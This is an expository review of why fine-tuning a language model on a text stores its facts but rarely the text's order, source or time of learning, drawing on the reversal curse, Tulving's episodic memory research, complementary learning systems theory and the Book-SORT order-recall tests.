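# Why fine-tuning on a text does not reliably store its episodes: parametric memory and episodic recall in transformer models

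## What a model learns from a text and what it means to recall an episode

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly all of them use the transformer architecture, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, which is called pre-training. They often then train it further on a smaller collection, such as a company's manuals, a novel, or last month's news, which is called fine-tuning. Afterwards the model can often answer questions about what the new text says, yet fail when someone asks where a passage appeared in the text, which document contained a claim, or when the model learned it. The two competing explanations are that training never stored the missing information, or that it stored the information in a form that ordinary questions don't retrieve.

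### Weights and context

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, billions of them in a large model. At each position in a training text the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that really does come next gets a higher one. This is next-token prediction. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity to reduce is

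L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the true token at position t after seeing the tokens before it. The training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect L, shifts the weights accordingly and moves on to other text. It writes no separate copy of the text into the model. What a document leaves behind is a set of small changes to the weights, laid over the changes from every other document.

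When someone later uses the model, the weights normally stay fixed. The prompt passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes internal values, called activations, for every token. It caches some of these so that each new token can draw on the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "parametric memory" for what pre-training and fine-tuning consolidate in the weights, and "contextual memory", also called in-context memory, for the activations and caches that the current input produces. *Learning to Remember* (2026) separates the two by how long they last, since a cache usually serves one session while a change to the weights carries over into later ones. Developers can also store documents outside the model, but a search program then has to copy the relevant passage into the input before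 the model can use it.

When a user pastes a report into the prompt, the prompt contains all the report's tokens in their original order, including the heading, and the model can attend to any of them. After fine-tuning on the same report, the model has only its altered weights to work from.

Fine-tuning on a text usually means more next-token prediction on that text. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers. It leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. BA still counts as parametric memory, since it persists between sessions and can be merged into W. But LoRA limits the kind of change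 training can make, so a failure after a small LoRA run may come from that limit and be weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

### Semantic, episodic and source memory

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in humans. According to Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, he defined episodic memory as a system for "temporally dated episodes or events, and temporal-spatial relations among these events". Semantic memory was organised knowledge of words, concepts and the relations among them, with no record of how a person had acquired it. For example, most people who know that George Washington was the first president of the United States could not say who first told them.

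Tulving later made the definition stricter. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) describes episodic memory as concerning "what", "where" and "when", and concedes an error in the 1972 account. Psychologists had treated the recall of words from a list as a test of episodic memory, but they were mostly testing only the "what". They also assumed that a correct answer showed conscious recollection, but a person may know that a word was on the list without remembering its appearance there. By 2002, Tulving considered re-experiencing one's own past essential to episodic memory and probably unique to humans.

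Researchers who study language models mostly set aside the question of experience and ask whether a system can retrieve a particular event or passage together with its context. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, name five properties that a model's episodic memory would need. It would have to last, support explicit answers and reasoning, form after a single exposure, be specific to one occurrence, and keep the relations between that occurrence and its surroundings. The single-exposure requirement comes from complementary learning systems theory, which assigns fast and slow learning to different systems in the brain. *Position* rates efficient fine-tuning methods as providing lasting storage and explicit use but not the other three properties, and in-context memory as providing everything except lasting storage. These ratings are judgements from a position paper that reviews other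 people's methods, so they are better read as a hypothesis about fine-tuning than as a measurement of it.

Source memory is closely related. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, define it as memory for the contextual features of an event or piece of information, including temporal, spatial and social features. For a language model, the question is usually only which document or speaker the information came from.

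People can remember a fact but forget its source. In *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984), two experimenters read invented statements to 24 students, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. The students then answered questions about the statements and said how they knew the answers. The half tested after twenty minutes recalled 55 per cent of the invented facts, and named the right experimenter for 85 per cent of those. The half tested after a week recalled 31 per cent, and named the right experimenter for only 58 per cent of those. When this second group got the source wrong, they nearly always named the other experimenter. For just 6 per cent of the facts they recalled, they said they had guessed or had learned the fact from somewhere else, such as a newspaper.

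Eight patients with severe memory disorders did a similar task with delays of seconds or minutes, and recalled about as much as the students who had waited a week. Yet for 39 per cent of the facts they recalled, they had no recollection that either experimenter had told them. Schacter and colleagues call the students' kind of mistake source forgetting and the patients' kind source amnesia. The procedures differed, so the comparison is a little rough, but a generally weak memory does not seem enough to explain the gap. These results suggest that a test for a model should allow for both errors, because choosing the wrong document is a different failure from treating the claim as common knowledge. They do not show that a neural network forgets as a patient does.

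### Three meanings of "episode"

In research on language models, "episode" can mean an event that a text narrates, a passage and its position in the text, or the model's exposure to the text during training. A human reader usually reads the pages in order, but a model may be trained on chapter nine before chapter two, because developers commonly cut long texts into pieces and shuffle them.

Each meaning of recall needs its own evidence. A question about a narrated event mainly tests memory for the text's content, even when the answer is a date such as "4 May", because the date is part of that content. To test memory for position, an experimenter has to ask about the arrangement of passages and make sure that the answer cannot be inferred from the plot. To test memory for the encounter with a text, the experimenter has to control the training schedule and know when the model was trained on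 each text. Results for text in the prompt do not necessarily apply to text learned in training. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), for instance, concerns order memory for material in the model's current input, where the original sequence is still available.

### One report and six questions

Take this invented report:

> *Orrin Valley Bulletin*, issue 12. Mirela Castane closed the Orrin Bridge on 4 May. By evening a ferry was carrying passengers across the river. That morning Castane had found a crack in the bridge's third pier.

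Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several hundred such reports in two rounds, a month apart, and this one appears only in the first round. Six questions then test different things.

| Question | Wording | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which bridge did Mirela Castane close? | The Orrin Bridge | Semantic memory, in the report's own wording and direction |
| Paraphrased | Castane stopped the traffic over a river crossing. What is the crossing called? | The Orrin Bridge | Semantic memory that does not depend on the wording |
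| Reversed | Who closed the Orrin Bridge? | Mirela Castane | Semantic memory, starting from the other end of the fact |
| Order | Which does the report mention first, the ferry or the crack? | The ferry | Episodic recall of position in the text |
| Document | Which publication carried the report of the closure? | *Orrin Valley Bulletin*, issue 12 | Source memory |
| Time of learning | Did the report belong to the first or the second round of training? | The first | Episodic recall of the training encounter |

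Researchers use reversed questions like this one to study the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when given B.

The report deliberately tells its events out of order. Castane found the crack before the ferry started, but the report mentions the ferry first, so a model that reconstructs the likely course of events will get the order question wrong. This design follows a rule that Renoult and Rugg report from Tulving's later work, that a task counts as episodic if nobody could succeed at it without information about the specific episode. A single right answer would prove little, because a guess between two options is right half the time. An experimenter would need many reports, some that tell events in the order they happened and some that don't.

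The training data contains the answer to the document question because the *Bulletin*'s name appears in the heading above the report, so it was among the tokens that the model learned to predict or to predict from. If the developer had stripped out the headings, the data would not contain the answer. The question of when the model learned the report is harder still. The report contains no reference to a training round, so the model would need some trace of the encounter itself, or a clue such as a difference in style between the two rounds, to answer correctly.

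### Never stored, or stored and out of reach

Psychologists faced the same two explanations decades ago. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) call information available if it is in memory at all, and accessible if a person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They read lists of words, grouped by category, to high-school students and analysed 929 sets of answers. Half the students in each class then wrote down the words they remembered without help, while the other half did so with the category names in front of them. Both halves were treated the same until the recall test, so any difference in recall could only come from access. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the category names raised average recall by 19.8 words, or 126 per cent.

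Cues can also help people guess, so Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether guessing explained the benefit. On one list where the benefit was much smaller, students with cues wrote down an average of 3.1 more words than students without cues. If those extra words had come from free association to the category names, they would have included about 0.16 correct words. The actual gain in correct words was more than ten times as large.

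Symeonidou and Kuhlmann applied similar logic to memory for sources. Their 146 participants heard each word from one of two speakers, then saw it in print and said who had spoken it. In a second test, they heard the word again from both speakers in turn. Source memory was better in the second test, especially when the speakers were alike, so some sources that had seemed forgotten were still in memory.

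In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a language model never encoded (empty shelves) from facts that it encoded but cannot recall (lost keys). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having encoded a fact if, given the original text up to the point where the answer should appear, it supplies the answer in more than half of its gradable attempts, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question that replaces it. It counts as knowing the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions asked without that text, two direct and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this test, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they did not reason before answering.

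Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one or more of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds at all four. Wikipedia facts also tend to appear in many documents and wordings during pre-training, whereas the Castane report exists in only one. It is therefore a serious possibility that models store facts from pre-training that they fail to recall, but the result does not establish what happens to a text used only in fine-tuning, and it does not cover order, source or time of learning.

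Failed recall is also weaker evidence than successful recall. A right answer to a better cue shows that the information was stored, provided guessing cannot account for it, but when every cue fails, one that the experimenter hasn't tried might still work. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's activations to look inside it, which Tulving could not do with human memory. But a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is missing either.

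The six questions need not all have the same explanation. Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal (1998), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory*, write that the parts of an episode must be linked when the memory forms. If they are linked poorly, people retrieve fragments without knowing how or when they got them. A model might likewise have stored that Castane closed the bridge and that an *Orrin Valley Bulletin* exists, with nothing in its weights connecting the two. A better-worded question could then help the model recall the fact when asked about it in reverse, but not the document it came from.

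## Theory: what next-token training rewards and what it leaves out

Each term in the training loss, −log p(token | preceding tokens), scores the model's prediction of one token from the tokens before it. The first step in the theory is to determine which questions this training prepares a model to answer.

### What one sentence trains

Take the opening of the invented report about the Orrin Bridge, and treat each phrase as a single token to keep the list short. Training on it raises four probabilities:

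- p(Mirela Castane | the heading)
- p(closed | the heading, Mirela Castane)
- p(the Orrin Bridge | the heading, Mirela Castane closed)
- p(on 4 May | the heading, Mirela Castane closed the Orrin Bridge)

Answering "Which bridge did Castane close?" requires a probability close to the third one on the list. Answering the reversed question, "Who closed the bridge?", requires the probability of Castane's name given the bridge, which is not on the list. The model is trained to predict her name only after a newspaper heading.

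In the report's last sentence, which begins "That morning Castane had found a crack", the model does have to predict the name after the bridge has appeared. But the name also appears two sentences earlier, so the model can lower its loss by copying it from there and has little need to store a link from bridge to person in its weights.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the training objective matters in this way. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented people that always gave the name first. Two of the models, from the GLM family, can learn either by next-token prediction or by blank infilling, in which the model fills a hidden span using the text on both sides. After next-token training, both GLM models and two Llama models scored 59 to 72 per cent on reworded questions in the trained direction, but 0 per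 cent when they had to produce the name from the description. After blank infilling, the GLM models scored 88 and 74 per cent on the reversed task. Both kinds of training used LoRA, so LoRA's limits cannot explain the zeros.

Blank infilling could help because the model sees the text on both sides of a gap, or because the gap sometimes contains the name. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, separated these explanations by training models with masked words but never masking the source entity, the A in "A is B". On all three data sets where they could run the comparison, reversal accuracy fell to 0 per cent, from between 16.7 and 100 per cent with ordinary masking.

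Their method for left-to-right models hides some words in a copy of the sentence, places that copy before the full sentence, and computes the loss on the full sentence. When the hidden words never included A, the model still had to predict A in the full sentence, but it could copy A from the earlier version. Reversal accuracy was zero, as one would expect from the copying argument about Castane's second mention.

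### Why Bayes' rule does not supply the reverse

Probability theory has a formula for turning p(B | A) into p(A | B):

p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / Σ p(B | A′) p(A′)

The sum runs over every candidate A′. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names, and a model gives "the Orrin Bridge" a probability of 0.9 after "Mirela Castane closed" and 0.0001 after each of the other 999 names followed by "closed". The formula gives Castane a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.0999), or about 90 per cent.

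A researcher with access to the model's probabilities could do this calculation by putting each of the 1,000 names in front of "closed the Orrin Bridge" and comparing the scores. When the model answers the reversed question, it passes the question through its layers once for each token of the answer, without testing the names one by one. A network could learn a shortcut that gives the same result, but only if training rewarded it, and training on the forward sentence does not.

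A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and "Mirela Castane closed the Orrin Bridge" is a different string from "The Orrin Bridge was closed by Mirela Castane". The model can therefore give the first a high probability and the second a very low one without being inconsistent. Bayes' rule would connect the two probabilities only if something treated the strings as the same fact, and no term in the loss does so.

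A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can check candidate names one at a time, but it must first produce the name Castane, which is the hard step. A multiple-choice question supplies the names, so free answers and multiple-choice answers may give quite different impressions of what a model has stored. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, a fact that the model can score in the forward direction but cannot produce in reverse is available but not accessible.

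### Sources, order and time of learning

Asking which document a story came from poses the same problem as the reversed question. A heading comes before its article, so training raises p(article | heading), but the answer depends on p(heading | article). Even the forward link may be weak, because once the context contains a sentence or two about Castane and the bridge, those words predict the next ones far better than "issue 12" does. If the developer cuts a long document into pieces, only the first piece has the heading. A developer could train the reverse link by putting a document identifier after the text.

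Order is harder to recover, because no training target in the report depends on comparing the positions of two passages. Next-token training does teach which sentence follows which at short range, so a model that had learned the report word for word could recite it and find that the ferry comes before the crack. In a novel, this could mean reciting hundreds of pages between two scenes. The recitation also breaks wherever the developer has split the book into separate training sequences. A transformer does receive position information, but positions are normally counted from the start of the current sequence, so they don't show where a passage falls in the book.

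Next-token training has no target for when the model learned a text. The loss on the Castane report would be computed from its tokens in the same way whether the report appeared in the first round of training or the second.

The way training combines documents adds to the difficulty. With plain gradient descent, the weights after K steps are

θ_K = θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

where θ₀ is the starting weights, η is the learning rate and g_k is the gradient from the k-th batch of text, which gives the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. The developer keeps only the total. A total of 12 does not reveal whether it came from 7 and 5 or from 9 and 3, and no part of θ_K has a label for the document behind it. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe learning of this kind as adjusting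 a set of parameters, and call the adjustment "the only residue of the example". Some adjustments build on one another and others cancel out.

Some trace of a document or a date may survive when training sums its updates into the weights. Each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, so the order of training affects the result, and later documents can partly overwrite earlier ones. A model with billions of weights also has room for updates that barely overlap. According to the theory, however, next-token training does not reward keeping such a trace in a form the model can use in an answer.

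### The general claim about latent information

All of this concerns what training rewards directly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the same qualification when it describes the reverse prediction as "not directly reinforced by the forward example". But models answer many questions that training never directly rewarded, including the reworded ones in Lv and colleagues' experiment, so the loss argument also needs a claim about which kinds of generalisation to expect.

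Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues sketch such a claim in *Latent learning* (2025). The name comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places. They had learned where the food and water were when they had no use for either.

In Lampinen and colleagues' sketch, x is an input such as a document, t is a task cue such as a question about it, and f(x, t) is the correct answer. A model trains on the sequence [x, t, f(x, t)] and learns to reproduce all of it, including x. The model has also learned to answer another question, t′, about other documents. They claim that training on x with t will not in general prepare the model to answer t′ about x when x is no longer in its context, even if the model could have predicted that t′ might come up and could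 have answered it with x in context.

In their example, x is "Plato taught Aristotle", t is "Who did Plato teach?" and t′ is "Who taught Aristotle?". An empty context, x′, stands for the document's absence.

| Condition | Sequence | What the model has in its input | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward with context | [x, t, f(x, t)] | Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
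| Forward without context | [x′, t, f(x, t)] | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| Reversed with context | [x, t′, f(x, t′)] | Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle? | Correct |
| Reversed without context | [x′, t′, f(x, t′)] | Who taught Aristotle? | Usually wrong |

A model that succeeds in the two middle conditions has learned the fact and can reverse a statement of that kind, so a failure in the last condition must have another cause. Lampinen and colleagues propose retrieving the original document and putting it back into the context, which turns the last condition into the third. They report that this helped in experiments on reversals and several other tasks.

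The sketch fits most of the six questions about the Castane report, because their answers are latent in x. The exception is the question about the training round, whose answer is not in x at all. Putting the report back into the context would not reveal when the model learned it unless the outside store also kept a date.

Lampinen and colleagues present the sketch as an intuition and do not define its boundaries precisely. In ordinary text, the document, the question and the answer are not cleanly separate. Associations can also let a model answer correctly without having read the fact. If every other bird in the training data has wings, for example, a model can say that eagles do too. They also discuss earlier work in which models combined facts from separate documents. Models that had learned that Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German, could answer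 in German when told to respond as Latent's AI. They suggest that associations may explain this too, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute because one can attribute almost any success to an association after the fact, so a fair test has to remove the associations beforehand.

### A model small enough to analyse

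Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, derive the failure mathematically for very small networks. Their simplest model reads one token, x, and predicts the next, y. Each token has a fixed vector, and all the learning takes place in one square matrix of weights, Θ:

score(y | x) = xᵀΘy

The model exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities.

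Suppose each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The score for token j after token i is then Θᵢⱼ, the entry in row i and column j. The score for i after j is a separate entry, Θⱼᵢ. Training on the pair (i, j) raises Θᵢⱼ and lowers the other entries in row i. It does not change row j, the only row the model uses to predict i from j.

The Bayes calculation would have to use a column of the matrix. Column j contains the score of j after every possible first token. An outside observer could normalise the rows and then read down column j to identify i, but the model itself only uses the matrix one row at a time.

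Zhu and colleagues prove their result for a less artificial case, in which the vectors are random and, in a high enough dimension d, nearly at right angles to one another. The training set contains many pairs in both orders, comparable to "this author wrote this book" and "this book is by this author", so the model has every chance to learn that the relation reverses. One further pair appears in a single order. With high probability, at every time t in training,

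L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

Here L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on the missing reversal, and ε can be arbitrarily small if d is large enough. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its initial value leaves the reversal loss at no less than 93 per cent of its own initial value. The result also covers a model that starts from pre-trained weights, as long as its initial predictions about the new pairs are weak.

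They then prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences: an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above 1/M in the direction missing from training, where M is the vocabulary size. The same analysis shows that a model that learns A → B and B → C from separate sentences does not learn to go directly from A to C, although it can get there by writing out B first. According to the theory, a multi-hop question might fail for this reason.

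The proofs rest on the strong assumptions that each entity is one token, the network has at most one layer, and the transformer's effective weights start at zero. Zhu and colleagues checked the conclusion on a 24-layer network with a vocabulary of about 800 tokens, training it on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. On average over ten runs, the network predicted the untrained order of those 60 pairs no better than a uniform guess. Lv and colleagues counted only exact answers, so their scores of zero could have hidden a small rise in the probability of the right name. Zhu and colleagues measured the probability itself and found no such rise.

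Their 24-layer network is deep, but its training data is small and artificial. Pre-training on ordinary text gives related words overlapping vectors, which allow an update about one thing to affect another. The proofs show that the loss doesn't force a model to learn the reverse fact from the forward one, but they don't show that a large pre-trained model can never do so. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that even a one-layer transformer can learn reversals if researchers add a form of regularisation to the training data. This rules out the claim that left-to-right models can't learn reversals. It doesn't rule out the narrower claim about what forward sentences teach by themselves, because the method changes the data.

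### Complementary learning systems

Lampinen and colleagues take the idea of restoring the document from complementary learning systems theory. In McClelland and colleagues' version, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores each new experience quickly. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes its connections only slightly each time and gradually learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays its memories, including during sleep, and each replay adjusts the neocortex a little more.

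McClelland and colleagues used a simulation to explain why two systems are needed. They trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, repeatedly, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals as flightless swimmers. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, but this barely disturbed what it had already learned. Fine-tuning on a single new text, without older material, resembles training on the penguin facts alone.

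In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) call a system parametric if it learns a function from its data without storing each data point, and they class deep networks with the slow neocortical system. On their account, the hippocampus gives similar experiences distinct patterns of activity and can restore a whole pattern from a part of it, so that the sight of a watering hole brings back the memory of a lion seen there.

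The theory allows slow learning to preserve a source. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone who saw Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on television, during a party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. If later reactivations share only Armstrong's words, the neocortex will retain the words but not the party. If they also share the time and place, it will gradually learn those too. For a language model, this suggests that a source can enter the weights if training keeps repeating it together with the fact, and a heading that appears once, above one article, provides little of that repetition.

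The analogy gives some reason to expect weights to favour what many texts share, and to expect a separate store of whole episodes to help. It does not explain the reversal curse, because McClelland and colleagues assume that any part of a neocortical memory can cue the rest, whereas next-token training always runs from left to right. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* describes a later mathematical model in which the neocortex learns to produce the activity of one neuron from that of others, for many different groups of neurons, with no single reading direction. In the original theory, the reason for a fast store was to protect old knowledge from interference. Lampinen and colleagues added the idea that it makes old experiences more flexible to use.

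Neuroscientists also dispute how sharply the hippocampus and neocortex divide the work of learning. Kumaran and colleagues themselves amended the theory, accepting that the hippocampus supports some generalisation and that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already contains. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* points out that people often learn structure within minutes, which suggests that the hippocampus has a role in that learning too. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* goes further and finds insufficient evidence for two systems that differ in speed or stability. So the lack of a hippocampus does not by itself explain a language model's failures.

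An official closing a damaged bridge fits what a pre-trained model has already learned about bridges, while the number 12 in "issue 12" is arbitrary. The second amendment therefore suggests that a model might learn the event from fewer repetitions than it needs for the source, even if training rewarded both equally, and this can be tested.

### Predictions and possible refutations

If the training text states a fact in only one direction, the theory predicts that the model will answer reworded forward questions well and reversed questions at near-chance accuracy. Adding the reversed sentence to the training text should correct the reversed answers for that fact. It would count against the theory if a model trained strictly in one direction reliably answered reversed questions, provided the experimenter had excluded associative clues and written-out reasoning. It would also count against the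 theory if larger models closed the gap with no change in the data, because the loss argument does not depend on model size.

A model should name a document more reliably if the document's identifier came after the text in training than if it came before, given the same number of repetitions. If position made no difference, the argument from p(article | heading) would be wrong or unimportant.

When the plot gives no clues, a model should be close to chance at judging the order of two distant passages, and better if the passages shared a training sequence. Accurate judgements across separate, shuffled sequences would be hard to reconcile with the theory. Asking a model when it learned something is a less decisive test. Later training can weaken earlier traces, so a model might date its knowledge slightly better than chance because it assigns lower probabilities to older material. Precise dating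 without any clue in the text would be a more serious problem for the theory.

Scoring candidates in the forward direction could help show whether information is missing or inaccessible. If a model cannot name the *Bulletin*, an experimenter could put each possible heading before the Castane report and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the report. If the right heading consistently gives the highest probability across many reports, and an untrained copy of the model shows no such preference, the weights contain the link but the ordinary question fails to retrieve it. If the right heading does no better than the others, the model probably never learned the link in either direction, and rewording the question is unlikely to help.

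## Tests of order recall after fine-tuning on books

If next-token training stores little about where passages appear in a text, a model fine-tuned on a novel should do badly when asked which of two passages came first. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*. They adapted it from psychology experiments that present a sequence to people or animals and later test whether they remember which of two parts came earlier.

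### The task and the nine books

The model has to say which of two short passages from a book, labelled A and B, appeared first. The prompt names the book, explains the task, gives both passages and repeats the question. In one example from Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, passage A is "Mademoiselle, it is of no importance what I think" and passage B is "I saw the reflection of that thought in Poirot's next question". Neither passage contains a clue to its position in the book. For the open models, the researchers also supplied the start of the answer, so that the next token would be A or B.

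The data set, Book-SORT, contains about 36,000 pairs of passages, each 20 or 50 words long, from nine books. Most are novels, but they include a physics book by Arthur Eddington and an essay on the English language. The books average 72,700 words. All nine had recently come out of copyright in the United States, which made them less likely to be in the models' pre-training data.

Pink and colleagues first asked eleven models about the books without giving them any of the text. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 57 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent. The models did slightly better on passages very close together or very far apart, perhaps because common sense suggests an order for some of these pairs. A high score therefore requires memory of the particular book.

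### With the text in the prompt

In the next condition, the prompt also contained an excerpt of 250 to 2,500 words that included both passages. Nine of the ten models tested scored between 77 and 95 per cent, and the tenth, Llama 2 7B, scored 56 per cent. Size mattered little among the better models, since Llama 3 8B scored 93 per cent and Llama 3 70B scored 92 per cent.

Accuracy fell as the excerpts got longer, even when they fitted well within a model's input limit. The best model's accuracy dropped from 95 to 79 per cent with excerpts of 10,000 or 20,000 words.

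The researchers also tried retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which copies passages from an outside store into the prompt. Their search program fetched two passages, averaging 183 words each, and put the one most similar to the query first. Accuracy was only 55 to 67 per cent. Ranking by similarity loses the order of the book, and the prompt gives no other information about it. When the researchers put the passages in their original order and counted only the cases in which the search had found the right ones, Llama 3 8B reached about 90 per cent. The prompt then already contained the order, so this result mostly shows that a retrieval system has to preserve it.

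### Fine-tuning on the books

For the test of parametric memory, Pink and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the books, then asked the order questions with no excerpt in the prompt. They updated all the weights, so the limits of LoRA cannot explain the outcome. They split the books into 5,000-word chunks, each with the book's title, which gave 116 training examples. They added 3,500 unrelated instruction-response examples because fine-tuning on books alone can make a model worse at following instructions. Training ran for five passes through this mixture, or about 95 weight updates.

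In one control, the models trained on the same instruction examples without the books, which shows whether the books add anything. In a second control, they trained on summaries of the books instead of the full text, which shows whether any benefit requires more than the gist of the plot.

Training on the books did not substantially improve accuracy over either control, and the fine-tuned models stayed close to chance. After each pass, the researchers compared models trained with and without the books, using a test based on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They found no significant difference for Llama or Mistral after any pass.

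The models had learned something from the books, however. The appendix reports their perplexity on the test passages, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, calculated as the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity was substantially lower after training on the books than after training on the instruction examples alone, so the failure on order isn't simply the result of a failed training run. Some of the improvement may come from the books' style and the characters' names. A comparison with chapters held back from training would show how much the models had learned about the passages themselves.

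A model can also lean towards the right answer without choosing it. Pink and colleagues therefore measured the probability of the correct letter as a share of the total probability given to A and B:

p(correct) / (p(A) + p(B))

After one pass, the models trained on the books did better on the logarithm of this measure than the controls, and the difference was statistically significant but very small. Pink and colleagues point out that it might come from training on long texts of any kind, since the instruction examples were much shorter. This weak result is the only sign in the study that fine-tuning might have stored some order.

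Fine-tuning only slightly reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy when the excerpt was in the prompt, from 93 per cent before training to 90 per cent after one pass and 88 per cent after three. The model could therefore still understand the question and compare two positions when the text was available. In the terms of Lampinen and colleagues' sketch, it succeeded on a new question with the document in context but failed on the same question without it.

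### Human readers

To test whether people can do this from long-term memory, the researchers recruited 155 people through Goodreads, an online community for readers. All had finished *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days, on average 7.5 days earlier. Each judged about ten pairs without access to the book, and the researchers kept only people who answered at least three of four plot questions correctly.

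The readers put the passages in the right order 64 per cent of the time for 50-word passages and 56 per cent for 20-word passages. Accuracy rose with the distance between passages, reaching 76 per cent for 50-word passages more than 25,000 words apart. When passages were less than about 4,000 words apart, readers did not reliably beat chance.

So people can remember the order of a book, but only roughly. They may also work some of it out from the plot, for instance by recalling whether a character was still alive in a scene. The study didn't test people who had never read the novel, so it doesn't show how much of the readers' success depended on remembering where scenes came in the book. A model could in principle reason the same way from summaries, but training on them didn't produce this reasoning.

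The human averages also make the models look worse than they should. The readers judged pairs from across the whole novel, but most Book-SORT pairs come from excerpts of 2,500 words or less, where the two passages are at most about 2,000 words apart. At such short distances, human readers might have scored close to chance too. It would be fairer to test fine-tuned models on passages tens of thousands of words apart.

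### What the failure leaves open

The theory predicts that a model should judge order better when both passages shared a training sequence, and pairs a short distance apart help test this. If a developer cuts a book into 5,000-word chunks, two passages 2,000 words apart land in the same chunk about 60 per cent of the time, and closer passages do so more often. If the fine-tuned models were tested on the data set's usual mix of distances, many of their test pairs had shared a chunk, yet the models barely improved. Separate scores for pairs within a chunk and pairs split across chunks would settle whether the prediction holds.

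Five passes may be too few for a model to memorise a chunk well enough to find the order by reciting it. Both fine-tuned models were also small, and Pink and colleagues used a fairly low learning rate. Their experiment is therefore much better evidence about light fine-tuning of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters than about transformers in general.

The question format is another weakness. Even with the text in the prompt, open models failed when asked which passage came second or last, so every test question asked which came first. The researchers also chose the wording that each model answered most accurately with the excerpt in the prompt. Wording that helps a model find the order in an excerpt may be a poor cue for recalling whatever the weights contain.

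The 2024 experiment also didn't train the models to answer order questions. Because it tested them with only one unpractised cue, it can't distinguish missing information from information the models couldn't access. A researcher could investigate this by fine-tuning a model on all nine books, adding order questions and answers for eight of them, and testing it on the ninth. If the model were clearly more accurate on the ninth book than one trained only on the other eight books and their questions, that would show that ordinary training had stored the ninth book's order and that the model had lacked a way to use it. Continued failure would fit Lampinen and colleagues' prediction about documents that are no longer in context.

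### Questions about narrated events

Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025), in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, test four parts of an episode besides order: when an event happened, where, who was there and what they did. They generated their own book so that no model could have seen it before. Each event combines a date, a place in or around New York, a main character and an activity. In one event, Ezra Edwards demonstrates cat leaps at a parkour workshop on a golf course on 13 September 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a chapter for each event, and the long version of the book has 196 chapters and about 103,000 tokens.

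Dates, places and people recur across chapters, so a question may match one event, several or none. To list everywhere the character Jackson Ramos went, for example, a model would have to find five locations in five chapters. Huet and colleagues score answers with F1, which combines the share of the correct items that the model names with the share of its named items that are correct. A perfect answer scores 1.

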